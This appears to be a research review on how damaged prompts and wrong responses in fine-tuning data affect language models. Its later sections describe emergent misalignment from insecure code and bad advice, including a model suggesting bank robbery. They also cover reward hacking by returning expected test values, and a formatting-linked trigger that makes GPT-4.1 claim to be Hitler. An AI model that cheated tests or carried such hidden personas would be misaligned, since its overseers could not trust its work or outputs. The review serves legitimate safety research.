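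The responses didn't need to be varied, either. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on one kind of task, then tested it on general requests. It won 23.7% of comparisons after training only on arithmetic problems and 22.9% after training only on poems, against 2.4% for the untuned model. When asked how US states got their names, the poetry-trained model explained it in prose. Adding three hand-written rules to the untuned model raised its win rate to 24.4%: increase the probability of stopping as the answer gets longer, penalise repeated words, and adjust the probabilities of 15 particular words.

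The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered nearly every request with a chess game and won only 2.1% of comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games open in very few ways. Copied sentences harmed translation for a similar reason. Training on a narrow set of responses can evidently be harmless or very damaging, depending on how easy their openings are to predict.

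An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, measured in more detail how much worse models do when trained without instructions. They trained four models on only the responses from three datasets, a method they called response tuning. People judged 87% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers acceptable when it had trained only on Dolly's responses, and 96% when it had trained on the instructions as well. With a larger dataset of GPT-4 responses, the figures were 97% and 99%. The same people rejected 95% of the untuned model's answers.

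When people compared the two models' answers, they called most pairs a tie, but they preferred the model trained with instructions about three times as often as the one trained without them. An and colleagues found that its winning answers often had a format better suited to the request. On GSM8K, an arithmetic test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.0 after training with instructions and 43.6 after training without them, while Gemma-2-9B lost only 1.4 points.

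These experiments suggest that models learn to match a request with a fitting reply mostly in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them what a reply looks like. If so, damaging the wording of instructions can do only limited harm, because the model isn't learning from them how to match requests with replies. Misleading instructions may not do much more harm. An and colleagues cite work by Po-Nien Kung and Nanyun Peng in which models trained with misleading task definitions generalised about as well as others, though only on tasks with a fixed set of possible answers.

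The result may extend to safety training. An and colleagues added between 100 and 500 refusals to a set of 1,000 responses, without the unsafe requests that had prompted them. The resulting models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models that had seen the requests, though they needed more examples to do so. They did not refuse harmless requests noticeably more often. But each refusal named the safety policy behind it, and so described the kind of request it belonged to. A bare "I can't help with that" would give the model much less information about the request.

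Responses alone also can't teach a model a link between prompts and responses that it didn't learn in pretraining. If a developer wants a model to give dosage advice to verified nurses and withhold it from everyone else, the model has to learn which prompts call for which response. Scrambling the words that identify the user would be far more harmful there than in a request to shorten a paragraph. None of the experiments with scrambled or missing instructions tested such a rule.

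### Putting some of the loss on the prompt

All of this assumes the usual loss, which covers only the response tokens. Chatterjee and colleagues tested a version that also covers the prompt. For a prompt with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

L = − (1/N) [ λₚ Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁) + λᵣ Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Here λₚ and λᵣ are the weights on the prompt and the response, and N is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. Setting λₚ to 0 and λᵣ to 1 gives the usual loss. They tried 35 combinations of weights on five models and three datasets, for a total of 525 fine-tuned models.

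The usual loss did not have the best average score in any of the 15 model-dataset pairings. The best weights beat it by a relative 6.55% on average. That figure overstates the gain, because the best of 35 settings on a given set of benchmarks will beat any particular one partly by chance. A second stage, which trained all the models further with DPO, gives a fairer estimate. The weights that had scored best before DPO still beat the usual loss by 2.44% afterwards.

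Training on the prompts alone (λᵣ = 0) also improved on the untuned model. With the largest dataset, scores rose on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, which measures conversational quality.

A model might therefore learn the noise as well. Any positive weight on the prompt trains it to predict misspellings such as "captial" as well as read them. Now suppose an instruction consists of ten different words in random order. Even if the model predicted exactly which words would appear, their order would add ln 10!, or about 15.1, to the loss. At a prompt weight of 0.2, that comes to 3.0, as much as the wrong city added in the earlier example about Australia's capital. Training can't reduce this loss because the order is random, so it would mostly make the training signal noisier.

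Predictable faults in prompts would be worse than random ones. If a generator leaves the same stray heading at the top of every prompt, the model can learn to write that heading. A developer who used the model to write new prompts would see it, though ordinary users might never see it because the responses remain clean.

Chatterjee and colleagues didn't add noise to their prompts, and Alajrami and colleagues didn't vary the loss, so the combination remains untested. Across the five models, those that predicted the training prompts less well tended to do best with a lower prompt weight. The rank correlation was 0.5 by one measure and 0.2 by another, which means little with five models but is a weak hint in the expected direction. Developers with messy prompts have good reason to exclude them from the loss.

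### Prompts that no longer support the answer

Some damage to a prompt removes information that the response depends on. Suppose "What is the capital of Australia?" loses the word "Australia" but the response is still "Canberra". An ideal learner trained on this pair will answer "Canberra" to "What is the capital of?" when it should ask which country the user means. The pair teaches the model to invent a missing fact, even though only the prompt is damaged.

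The scrambled data must contain pairs like this. In the version with every instruction damaged, random deletion removed a quarter of the words from about 20,000 instructions, and some of them will have lost an essential word. The accuracy tests would not reveal the effect, because every question in MMLU, BBH and GSM8K has an answer. Measuring it would require giving the model incomplete requests and counting how often it guesses. The finding that scrambled instructions do little harm therefore applies only to answerable questions.

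Ambiguous prompts are a milder problem in SFT than in preference training or RLVR. If "Tell me about Java" has one response about the island and another about the programming language, both are good answers, and a model that learns to give either has learned nothing false. In preference training, the label depends on which meaning the judge had in mind, so it can be wrong for the other meaning. In RLVR, a grader whose reference answer assumes one meaning marks correct answers to the other as wrong.

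### Distractors in the context

Irrelevant material in a prompt can also lower a model's score. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added either a random document, an unrelated chat or a "hard negative" to the prompts of 11 benchmarks. A hard negative is a passage that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it. Hard negatives cut the average score of Gemini-2.5-Pro, a strong model of 2025, from 77.8 to 48.0. The average is a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply.

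They then built NoisyInstruct, a training set in which many questions come with distractors, hints or both, and the answers remain the answers to the original questions. They used the same set for SFT and for reinforcement learning, where a judge model decided whether each final answer deserved a reward. Qwen3-4B gave these results on prompts with distractors:

| Distractor in the test prompt | No extra training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
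|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 |
| Unrelated chat | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 |
| Hard negative | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 |

SFT on noisy prompts made this model much worse at handling them, the opposite of what the scrambled instructions did for Qwen-7B on BBH. The larger Qwen3-30B also got worse. A third model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, raised its average on hard negatives from 6.3 to 14.7, but the starting average was low mostly because the model scored 0.8 on one tool-use test.

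Distractors in the prompts can't alone explain the fall after SFT, because reinforcement learning on the same training set mostly helped. Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older skills. The models had already learned to reason at length, and SFT made them imitate answers from another source, whereas reinforcement learning used answers they wrote themselves. SFT on the same answers with clean prompts might have done just as much damage.

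When Lee and colleagues also rewarded Qwen3-4B for picking out the helpful information in the prompt before answering, its score on hard negatives rose further, from 31.5 to 33.4. A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model ignored the distractor or was misled by it and guessed right.

### Why filtering prompts can still pay

Although models tolerate a lot of damage to their prompts, *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from removing bad ones. It assumes that poor prompts produce responses that are low and uneven in quality, so it judges each prompt by how good the rejected response in its preference pair is and how far the chosen one outscores it. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, filtering improved results on three tests of open-ended answers by 8.7% to 9.9% compared with unfiltered data. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the score on one of these tests,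 Arena-Hard, rose from 67.5 to 82.9.

This is consistent with the results on scrambled instructions. Alajrami and colleagues damaged their instructions after the responses had been written, so a confusing instruction still came with a good response. Yu and colleagues are concerned with prompts that lead to bad responses, which can happen when a model reads a confusing prompt before writing its response. Their filter also never measures the prompt directly. It removes poor responses along with the prompts blamed for them, so the gain could come from removing either.

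Filters in reinforcement learning have a similar ambiguity. The usual methods learn by comparing several answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt on which every answer gets the same reward. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training models to reason, works best when it keeps only prompts that the model gets wrong at least half of the time but not always. The easy prompts it drops have nothing wrong with them. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), on training a document-reading model, discards prompts whose average reward is very low because they may be unlearnable or have faulty reference answers. Developers can't tell which from the reward alone, so to repair such examples they have to read the prompt and check the reference answer too.

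## Fine-tuning on wrong or poor responses

SFT trains a model to reproduce the responses in its data, so one would expect wrong responses to do much more harm than garbled prompts. In experiments, the harm from bad responses has ranged from severe to slight. Careless answers in a fifth of the data reduced one model's score to almost zero, while other models trained only on solutions with wrong final answers improved almost as much as they would have with right ones.

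### Wrong advice on code, money, health and law

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned gpt-4o on data in which between 10% and 90% of the responses were wrong. Each run used 6,000 examples from a single field (code, finance, health or law). The errors were obvious or subtle, except in code, where all were obvious. They made one pass over the data, repeated each run with three random seeds, and used a judge model to rate the answers to new questions from the same field. A model trained mostly on obvious errors wrote that insurers never cover fire damage. A model trained mostly on subtle errors wrote that US patents go to whoever invented first, which used to be the rule.

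The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge rated poor or dangerous, worked out from the published counts.

| Share of wrong responses | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, obvious errors | 49 | 29 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Finance, obvious errors | 85 | 58 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance, subtle errors | 67 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Health, obvious errors | 77 | 56 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
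| Health, subtle errors | 84 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law, obvious errors | 90 | 41 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Law, subtle errors | 85 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data. They write in the abstract that it dramatically degrades performance in the field, and in the conclusion that it also makes the model much less safe. In the results section, they call the effect insignificant. The table supports the results section. With a quarter of the responses wrong, the judge found no bad answers in finance or health and one in law. In code, 5% of the answers were bad, against 4% before fine-tuning, a difference of one answer in 100.

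The steepest changes are between 10% and 25% *correct* data, so the authors may have confused the shares of correct and incorrect data. They seem to do so once in the results section, where they describe alignment improving "from 10% to 25% incorrect data".

They also report a threshold at 50% correct data, below which models become unreliable. Their testing method may have helped create this threshold, because they ran every evaluation at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. As with the 100 copies of the question about Australia, errors that make up a minority of the data can then be absent from the output even if the model has learned them. The zeros in the table therefore don't rule out that the models learned the errors.

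### The missing comparison

In the charts, the point marked "100% correct" is gpt-4o without fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a model on correct responses alone, so their comparison does not separate the harm from wrong responses from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Before fine-tuning, the judge gave 89 finance answers its top rating, excellent. After fine-tuning on data with obvious errors, it gave that rating to 17 answers when half of the training responses were wrong, 14 when a quarter were wrong and 16 when a tenth were wrong. In law, the number fell from 78 to 6, 5 and 9 at the same error rates. The numbers barely changed as errors became rarer, which suggests that the errors did not cause the losses. Most of the answers that lost the top rating were now good instead of excellent. The most likely cause is that even the correct training responses were plainer than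 what gpt-4o writes on its own, and the model learned to imitate them.

The data has other problems. The misalignment figures for health are a copy of those for finance, and the rows for subtle errors in finance and health cover only about 50 answers each. Ouyang and colleagues also attribute the correctness labels to three experts in one place and to OpenAI in another, so the noise rates are uncertain.

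### Half of the answers changed

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, made half of the responses wrong in three instruction datasets: Dolly, Cleaned Alpaca and Supernatural Instructions. A noise rate of 50% is plausible. They note that the creators of two machine-written datasets, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, reported error rates close to 50% in their own data.

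Das and colleagues made responses wrong with a script that replaced "True" with "False" and swapped numbers and multiple-choice answers. For free text, they used GPT-4 to change the meaning of the response so that it no longer answered the instruction correctly. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from each dataset and tested it on 1,000 examples from another. They report a drop in performance only for Supernatural Instructions.

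The kind of answer may explain the difference. Many tasks in Supernatural Instructions have a small, fixed set of answers, and flipping half of the answers to a true-or-false task leaves a model nothing to learn from them. A rewritten paragraph in Dolly, by contrast, is still fluent English on the right topic and in the right format. But the test scored answers by their similarity to a reference, as BLEU does, so it could easily have missed some harm.

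### A fifth of the answers written carelessly

The largest loss comes from *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), which describes a way to generate instruction data from lists of skills. Its researchers wondered how much harm a few lazy annotators would do. They took 2,000 examples and replaced 20% of the responses, either with one-paragraph answers or with long answers that were deliberately sloppy and unhelpful. They did this for two versions of the dataset, one with skills drawn from existing data and one with skills that a strong model had listed. Mistral-7B, a small pretrained model, gave these results on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model:

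| Responses replaced | Win rate, skills from existing data | Average length | Win rate, skills listed by a model | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 2,817 characters | 36.2% | 2,936 characters |
| 20% with short answers | 23.9% | 1,746 | 31.6% | 2,336 |
| 20% with sloppy answers | 0.8% | 1,104 | 24.6% | 2,435 |

The model's win rate fell from 31.6% to 0.8%. If it had learned to write a sloppy answer one time in five and lost all of those comparisons, its win rate would still have been about 25%, so nearly all of its answers must have become worse. The short answers had a similar effect. The average length fell to 1,746 characters, but it would have been about 2,250 even if a fifth of the model's answers had shrunk to nothing. The model seems to have blended the two kinds of answer into one, whereas an ideal learner reproduces the proportions in its data.

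The collapse to 0.8% needs some caution. The sloppy training answers were long, yet the model's own answers became less than half as long as before, which suggests that something else went wrong in training. On a second test, WildBench, the same model scored only slightly worse than the model trained on clean data. The other sloppy-trained model has the same WildBench score to two decimal places, so one of the figures may be a copying error. With skills listed by a model, the win rate fell to 24.6%, which is a large loss from 400 bad answers but not far below the 29% that simple proportion would give.

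### Reasoning that ends in the wrong answer

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers often train smaller models on traces from larger ones. They usually discard any trace whose final answer is wrong.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compared fine-tuning on right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, then fine-tuned several models on either the 22,222 solutions with right answers or the 25,778 with wrong ones. The models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones, and their gain in accuracy from fine-tuning was 94.7% as large. On tests of science, coding and general reasoning, the two groups differed by about one point on average.

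The comparison isn't perfectly even, because hard problems produce more wrong solutions than easy ones. The wrong set must therefore have contained more work on hard problems, which may have made up for some of the errors. Still, the wrong solutions clearly helped. When Yu and colleagues had only 512 right solutions, adding five times as many wrong ones raised a small model's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as they started with more right solutions.

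One reason fine-tuning can tolerate wrong solutions is that a solution with a wrong answer can be mostly right. For example, it may contain 40 correct steps and one multiplication error, and the loss is computed on all 41 steps. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) had models grade the intermediate steps in samples of 10,000 wrong solutions, and they graded most of the steps as correct. It also found that replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions in a training set with right ones left the fine-tuned model's performance about the same.

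### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged reasoning traces to find out which parts matter. They made many altered versions of a set of 4,618 correct traces from a reasoning model and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
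|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its steps hardly does. When they shuffled the steps, every sentence stayed intact but the steps no longer followed from one another, and the model gained nothing from training. When they deleted all the steps and kept only the correct, fully explained solution, the trained model did worse than the untrained one, perhaps because it learned to skip working that it needed.

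The collapse to 2.7 doesn't fit their conclusion, since replacing every digit changes only content, but it does fit the arithmetic of random noise. Each replacement was a random digit from 0 to 9, so a tenth of the replacements were right by chance. With 70% of digits replaced, the right digit still appears 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37% of the time, and each of the nine wrong digits only 7% of the time. With all of them replaced, every digit appears 10% of the time. This noise rate of 90% is the limit for a label with ten possible values, because the right digit is then no more common than any wrong one. Below that limit, the model could keep favouring the right digit. With every digit replaced, it learned to write meaningless numbers and lost the arithmetic it had before.

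### Errors that stay put and errors that spread

Qwen2.5-32B could already do arithmetic before Li and colleagues trained it. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) used Pythia-410m, a model about eighty times smaller, which had to learn the procedure from program-generated traces showing each calculation line by line. They corrupted only the output and left the question intact.

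One study compared two ways of adding errors to traces, the written steps of a calculation. In 58 + 67, the units give 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1, and the tens give 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, for a total of 125. *Static* noise changes the trace after the calculation is finished. The trace might state that the carry is 7, but the next line still adds 1 and the total is still 125. *Dynamic* noise changes a number during the calculation, so later steps use the wrong number. If the carry becomes 7, the tens give 5 + 6 + 7 = 18 and the trace ends with 185.

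Static noise did little harm. Pythia learned addition perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every trace were wrong, and failed when 90% were. The model tolerated less noise when finding the median of a list, because it also had to learn to divide by two. Dynamic noise was much more damaging. Performance collapsed on every task once the program altered more than half of the new numbers, and on medians at about 30%.

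Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can check each line against several earlier ones. If one carry is wrong but the lines around it are right, the model can learn to ignore the error. When an error spreads, however, most of the later lines agree with it. Traces also make the final answer more robust to noise. When Pythia was trained on answers alone, its accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the share of noisy examples rose.

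Real solutions with wrong final answers also contain errors that spread, since an error has to reach the answer to make it wrong, but they did little harm in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. This may be because less of each solution was wrong. A real solution can go wrong at one step, while a program that alters 30% of all new numbers corrupts nearly everything after the first few lines. The models that Yu and colleagues trained had also seen a lot of mathematics before, whereas Pythia was learning a procedure in an unfamiliar format.

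### Emergent misalignment

All these experiments measured whether answers were correct or useful, but wrong responses can also cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment to exclude bad answers that come from a loss of ability.

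Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions for each field, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 questions that might bring out malicious or illegal suggestions. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

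Models trained on the correct answers did not become misaligned. This comparison, which Ouyang and colleagues lacked, shows that fine-tuning alone did not cause the misalignment. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The difference may come partly from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

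To find out why this happens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active after training on bad answers. The most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

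Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many characters, some of them bad. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains thousands of harmful answers about car repair. The model can lower its loss by learning each wrong answer separately, or by becoming more like a character who gives harmful advice, which makes all of those answers more likely at once. A model that becomes more like this character would also be more likely to give harmful advice on other subjects, such as how to get money quickly.

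A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), tested the idea more directly. Before any fine-tuning, it identified a small set of internal directions linked to such characters. Blocking these directions throughout training on bad data cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never seen the bad data produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

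### How many bad responses it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect responses in different proportions, always using 6,000 in total. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the responses were bad, whereas with insecure code it did not appear until 75% were.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked their models general questions unrelated to the training field, and their thresholds are higher. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge rated as evil:

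| Share of wrong responses | 90% | 75% | 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, obvious errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance, obvious errors | 22.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Finance, subtle errors | 38.9 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Law, obvious errors | 29.7 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Law, subtle errors | 46.5 | 0 | 0 |

These figures don't rule out misalignment at lower shares of bad data. Emergent misalignment often appears in only a minority of a model's answers, and a test at temperature 0 is poorly suited to finding rare behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that measured rates also depend on the dataset, the model, the judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. The thresholds of 25% and 75% therefore describe particular experiments, and developers can't treat them as safety limits. Wang and colleagues note that much smaller shares of bad data have poisoned models in other research.

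The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the responses were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Someone who looked only at the model's answers would have missed this warning sign and concluded that 5% was harmless.

Bad code and malice don't always appear together. The gpt-4o model trained on 90% wrong code gave bad answers to about half of the coding questions but no evil answers to general ones, so a developer who tests only for malice would miss the bad code.

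Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and then fine-tuned it on secure code. Little more than a hundred examples lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice, from a different field, lowered it to 0.5%. When they tested a wider range of bad behaviours, some had not fully returned to normal by the end of a longer run. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Homeopathic Learning*, that adding clean data to poisoned data does not always weaken the poison's effect and can strengthen it.

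### Does it help that the model knows better?

A model that already knows the right answer may copy only the form of a wrong response and keep its knowledge, which would explain much of this. Wrong responses would then do harm only if their errors share a pattern that the model can learn.

Yu and colleagues found good evidence that models can learn form without learning errors. They tested models on the same problems whose wrong solutions had been used in training. Qwen3-4B-Base answered 13.1% of these problems correctly before training, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, and 36.4% after training on right ones. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy should have dropped. They also trained models only on problems that the models could already solve in at least seven attempts out of eight, and scores on other problems still rose. The models had little to learn from such problems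 except how to lay out their reasoning.

If existing knowledge protects a model, wrong solutions should be less useful on a task it can't yet do. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested both situations in *Shape of Thought*. On competition mathematics, Gemma-2-2B did better after training on a larger model's wrong solutions than on correct solutions written by people. They attribute this partly to style, because machine-written solutions are closer to what the model would write itself. They also trained three models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. The models could solve almost none of these puzzles beforehand.

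| Model | Accuracy after wrong solutions | Accuracy after right solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18% | 34% |

Training on wrong solutions in Countdown worked about half as well as training on right ones, a far bigger gap than Yu and colleagues found in mathematics. This supports the idea that a model's existing knowledge fills in what a wrong solution lacks. But a wrong solution also keeps less of what a right one contains in Countdown than in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues kept only wrong solutions that followed the puzzle's rules, so the models could learn the rules and how to search, but none of these solutions showed a successful search.

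Gpt-4o's prior knowledge did not protect it from bad training data. The judge rated all of its health answers good or excellent before fine-tuning, but rated about three quarters poor or dangerous after training on data in which 90% of the advice was obviously wrong. The version trained on bad financial advice recommended putting out a pan of burning oil with water, though gpt-4o had surely learned before fine-tuning that this spreads the fire. Prior knowledge can even make errors easier to pick up, as when faulty German harmed Llama-2 more than faulty Hausa did.

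The other part of the explanation, that errors do harm when they share a pattern, fits more of the results. The bad advice and the sloppy answers came from models instructed to write badly, so they had a common source that a model could learn to imitate. The wrong mathematics solutions came from a model's failed attempts at correct ones, and the mistakes varied from one problem to the next. In the research on persona directions, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields increased broad misalignment. A model trained on bad advice only about cars can learn a rule about cars, but a rule that covers cars, medicine and law has to be more general.

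Obviously wrong advice did no visible harm to gpt-4o when it made up 10% or 25% of the data, so a pattern in the wrong responses isn't enough by itself to cause harm. The amount of error within each response also matters. Most steps in a wrong mathematics solution are sound, whereas deliberately bad advice may have no sound part.

Mathematics offers the closest comparison between honest mistakes and deliberate ones. In mathematics, one of the eight fields Wang and colleagues tested, training on deliberately wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Yu and colleagues trained models on more than 25,000 wrong mathematics solutions, and the models became better at mathematics. However, Yu and colleagues measured accuracy rather than misalignment, so their models might still have failed a test for misalignment.

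## The same bad response under a different prompt

Whether a response is bad depends on its prompt, so a developer can turn a bad prompt-response pair into a good one by changing only the prompt. For example, code with a security hole is a bad answer for a customer who wants a login page, but a good one for a teacher who wants students to find the hole.

### Insecure code for a class

In their 2025 study of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues tested whether the same insecure code affects a model differently under different prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. One dataset paired ordinary coding requests with insecure code. A second kept the same responses, but each user message asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure coding. A third paired the original requests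 with secure code. Only the first dataset made models broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request explains the insecure code without malice by the assistant.

The first two datasets had identical responses, so the loss covered the same text. The difference in outcome must have come from the prompts.

When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, the model trained on teaching requests gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. With that message, a model trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching requests reached only 0.3%. Changing the training prompts removed most of the misalignment, but some remained in GPT-4.1 and appeared only when a prompt resembled the training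 data.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this idea into a training method. It has four steps:

1. Take SFT data whose responses teach something useful along with an unwanted habit.
2. Keep the responses, but add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the habit.
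3. Fine-tune as usual.
4. Use the model with ordinary prompts, without the added instruction.

Researchers generated the bad advice that made GPT-4o misaligned by asking a model for it, but they left that request out of the training prompts. Inoculation adds a similar request to those prompts.

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on reward hacking, which means earning a reward or passing a check without doing the task. Each prompt described a programming problem and gave one test, and each response was a function that just returned the value the test expected. They trained Qwen-2-7B on these responses alone, after adding instructions to the prompts, such as a request for code that passes the given test and fails on everything else. The model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, it even did better than the untrained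 model, although every training response was a cheat. It had probably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those responses. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding C#, worked much less well.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the method could separate two habits that always appear together. They rewrote the answers to arithmetic problems in all-caps Spanish, then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with different system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message). They tested each copy with "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise."

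| System prompt during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Asked for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asked for capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with the neutral prompt learned both habits together. The other two mostly learned the habit that their prompts didn't mention, and so wrote in a style that wasn't in their training data. The separation was less complete when the test prompt left out "Be concise". The model trained with a request for Spanish then answered in English capitals only 35% of the time.

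In a third experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code when given coding tasks. A longer prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a closely matched prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

### Why a requested response teaches less

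Both groups attribute the result to the size of the update. If a model already behaves badly when asked to, training it on bad behaviour under such a request changes it little.

Suppose one token determines whether a program cheats. SFT raises the score of the token in the training response by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Under an ordinary prompt, the cheating token might have a probability of 0.02, so the loss is about 3.9 and 1 − p is 0.98. Under a prompt that asks for cheating, the probability might be 0.9, so the loss is about 0.11 and 1 − p is 0.1. The increase in score is about a tenth as large under the second prompt, so training should also do less to make the model cheat in general.

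Wichers and colleagues express this as an approximate formula. Let T be the strength of a habit on a scale from 0 to 100. The training responses show it at level T\*, and the untrained model shows it at level Tₛ when given the added instruction. Training with the instruction then changes the habit under ordinary prompts by

k (T\* − Tₛ)

where k measures how fully the change carries over to prompts without the instruction. If the responses show the habit at 90, the instruction already brings it out at 80, and k is 1, the habit grows by only 10 points. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

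The formula also predicts that an instruction will stop the model from learning a useful habit if it happens to bring that habit out. When Wichers and colleagues trained on responses that were playful and brief, asking for brevity kept the model from becoming brief but let it become playful. When the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness kept the model from learning either trait, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

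Other evidence for the explanation is good but incomplete. In four settings, the instructions that brought out the behaviour most strongly before training also tended to work best during it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But Wichers and colleagues found that some instructions worked on Qwen-2-7B even though none had made it cheat before training. They suspect that this model, which had no instruction training, was poor at following instructions. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts that asked for harmful advice often failed to produce it, possibly because safety training made the model refuse.

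Tan and colleagues also showed that a prompt's effect depends on what the model has learned to associate with it. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the system prompt "You are Alice." Afterwards, it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage but used the same system prompt in the second, the model spoke German as Bob too.

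### What remains behind the prompt

A model can also lower its loss by learning to misbehave only on a certain kind of prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found strong signs of this with a dataset of 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when that formatting was present.

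They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was absent at test time. When it was present, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. In some models, the persona also returned with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so the outcome depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

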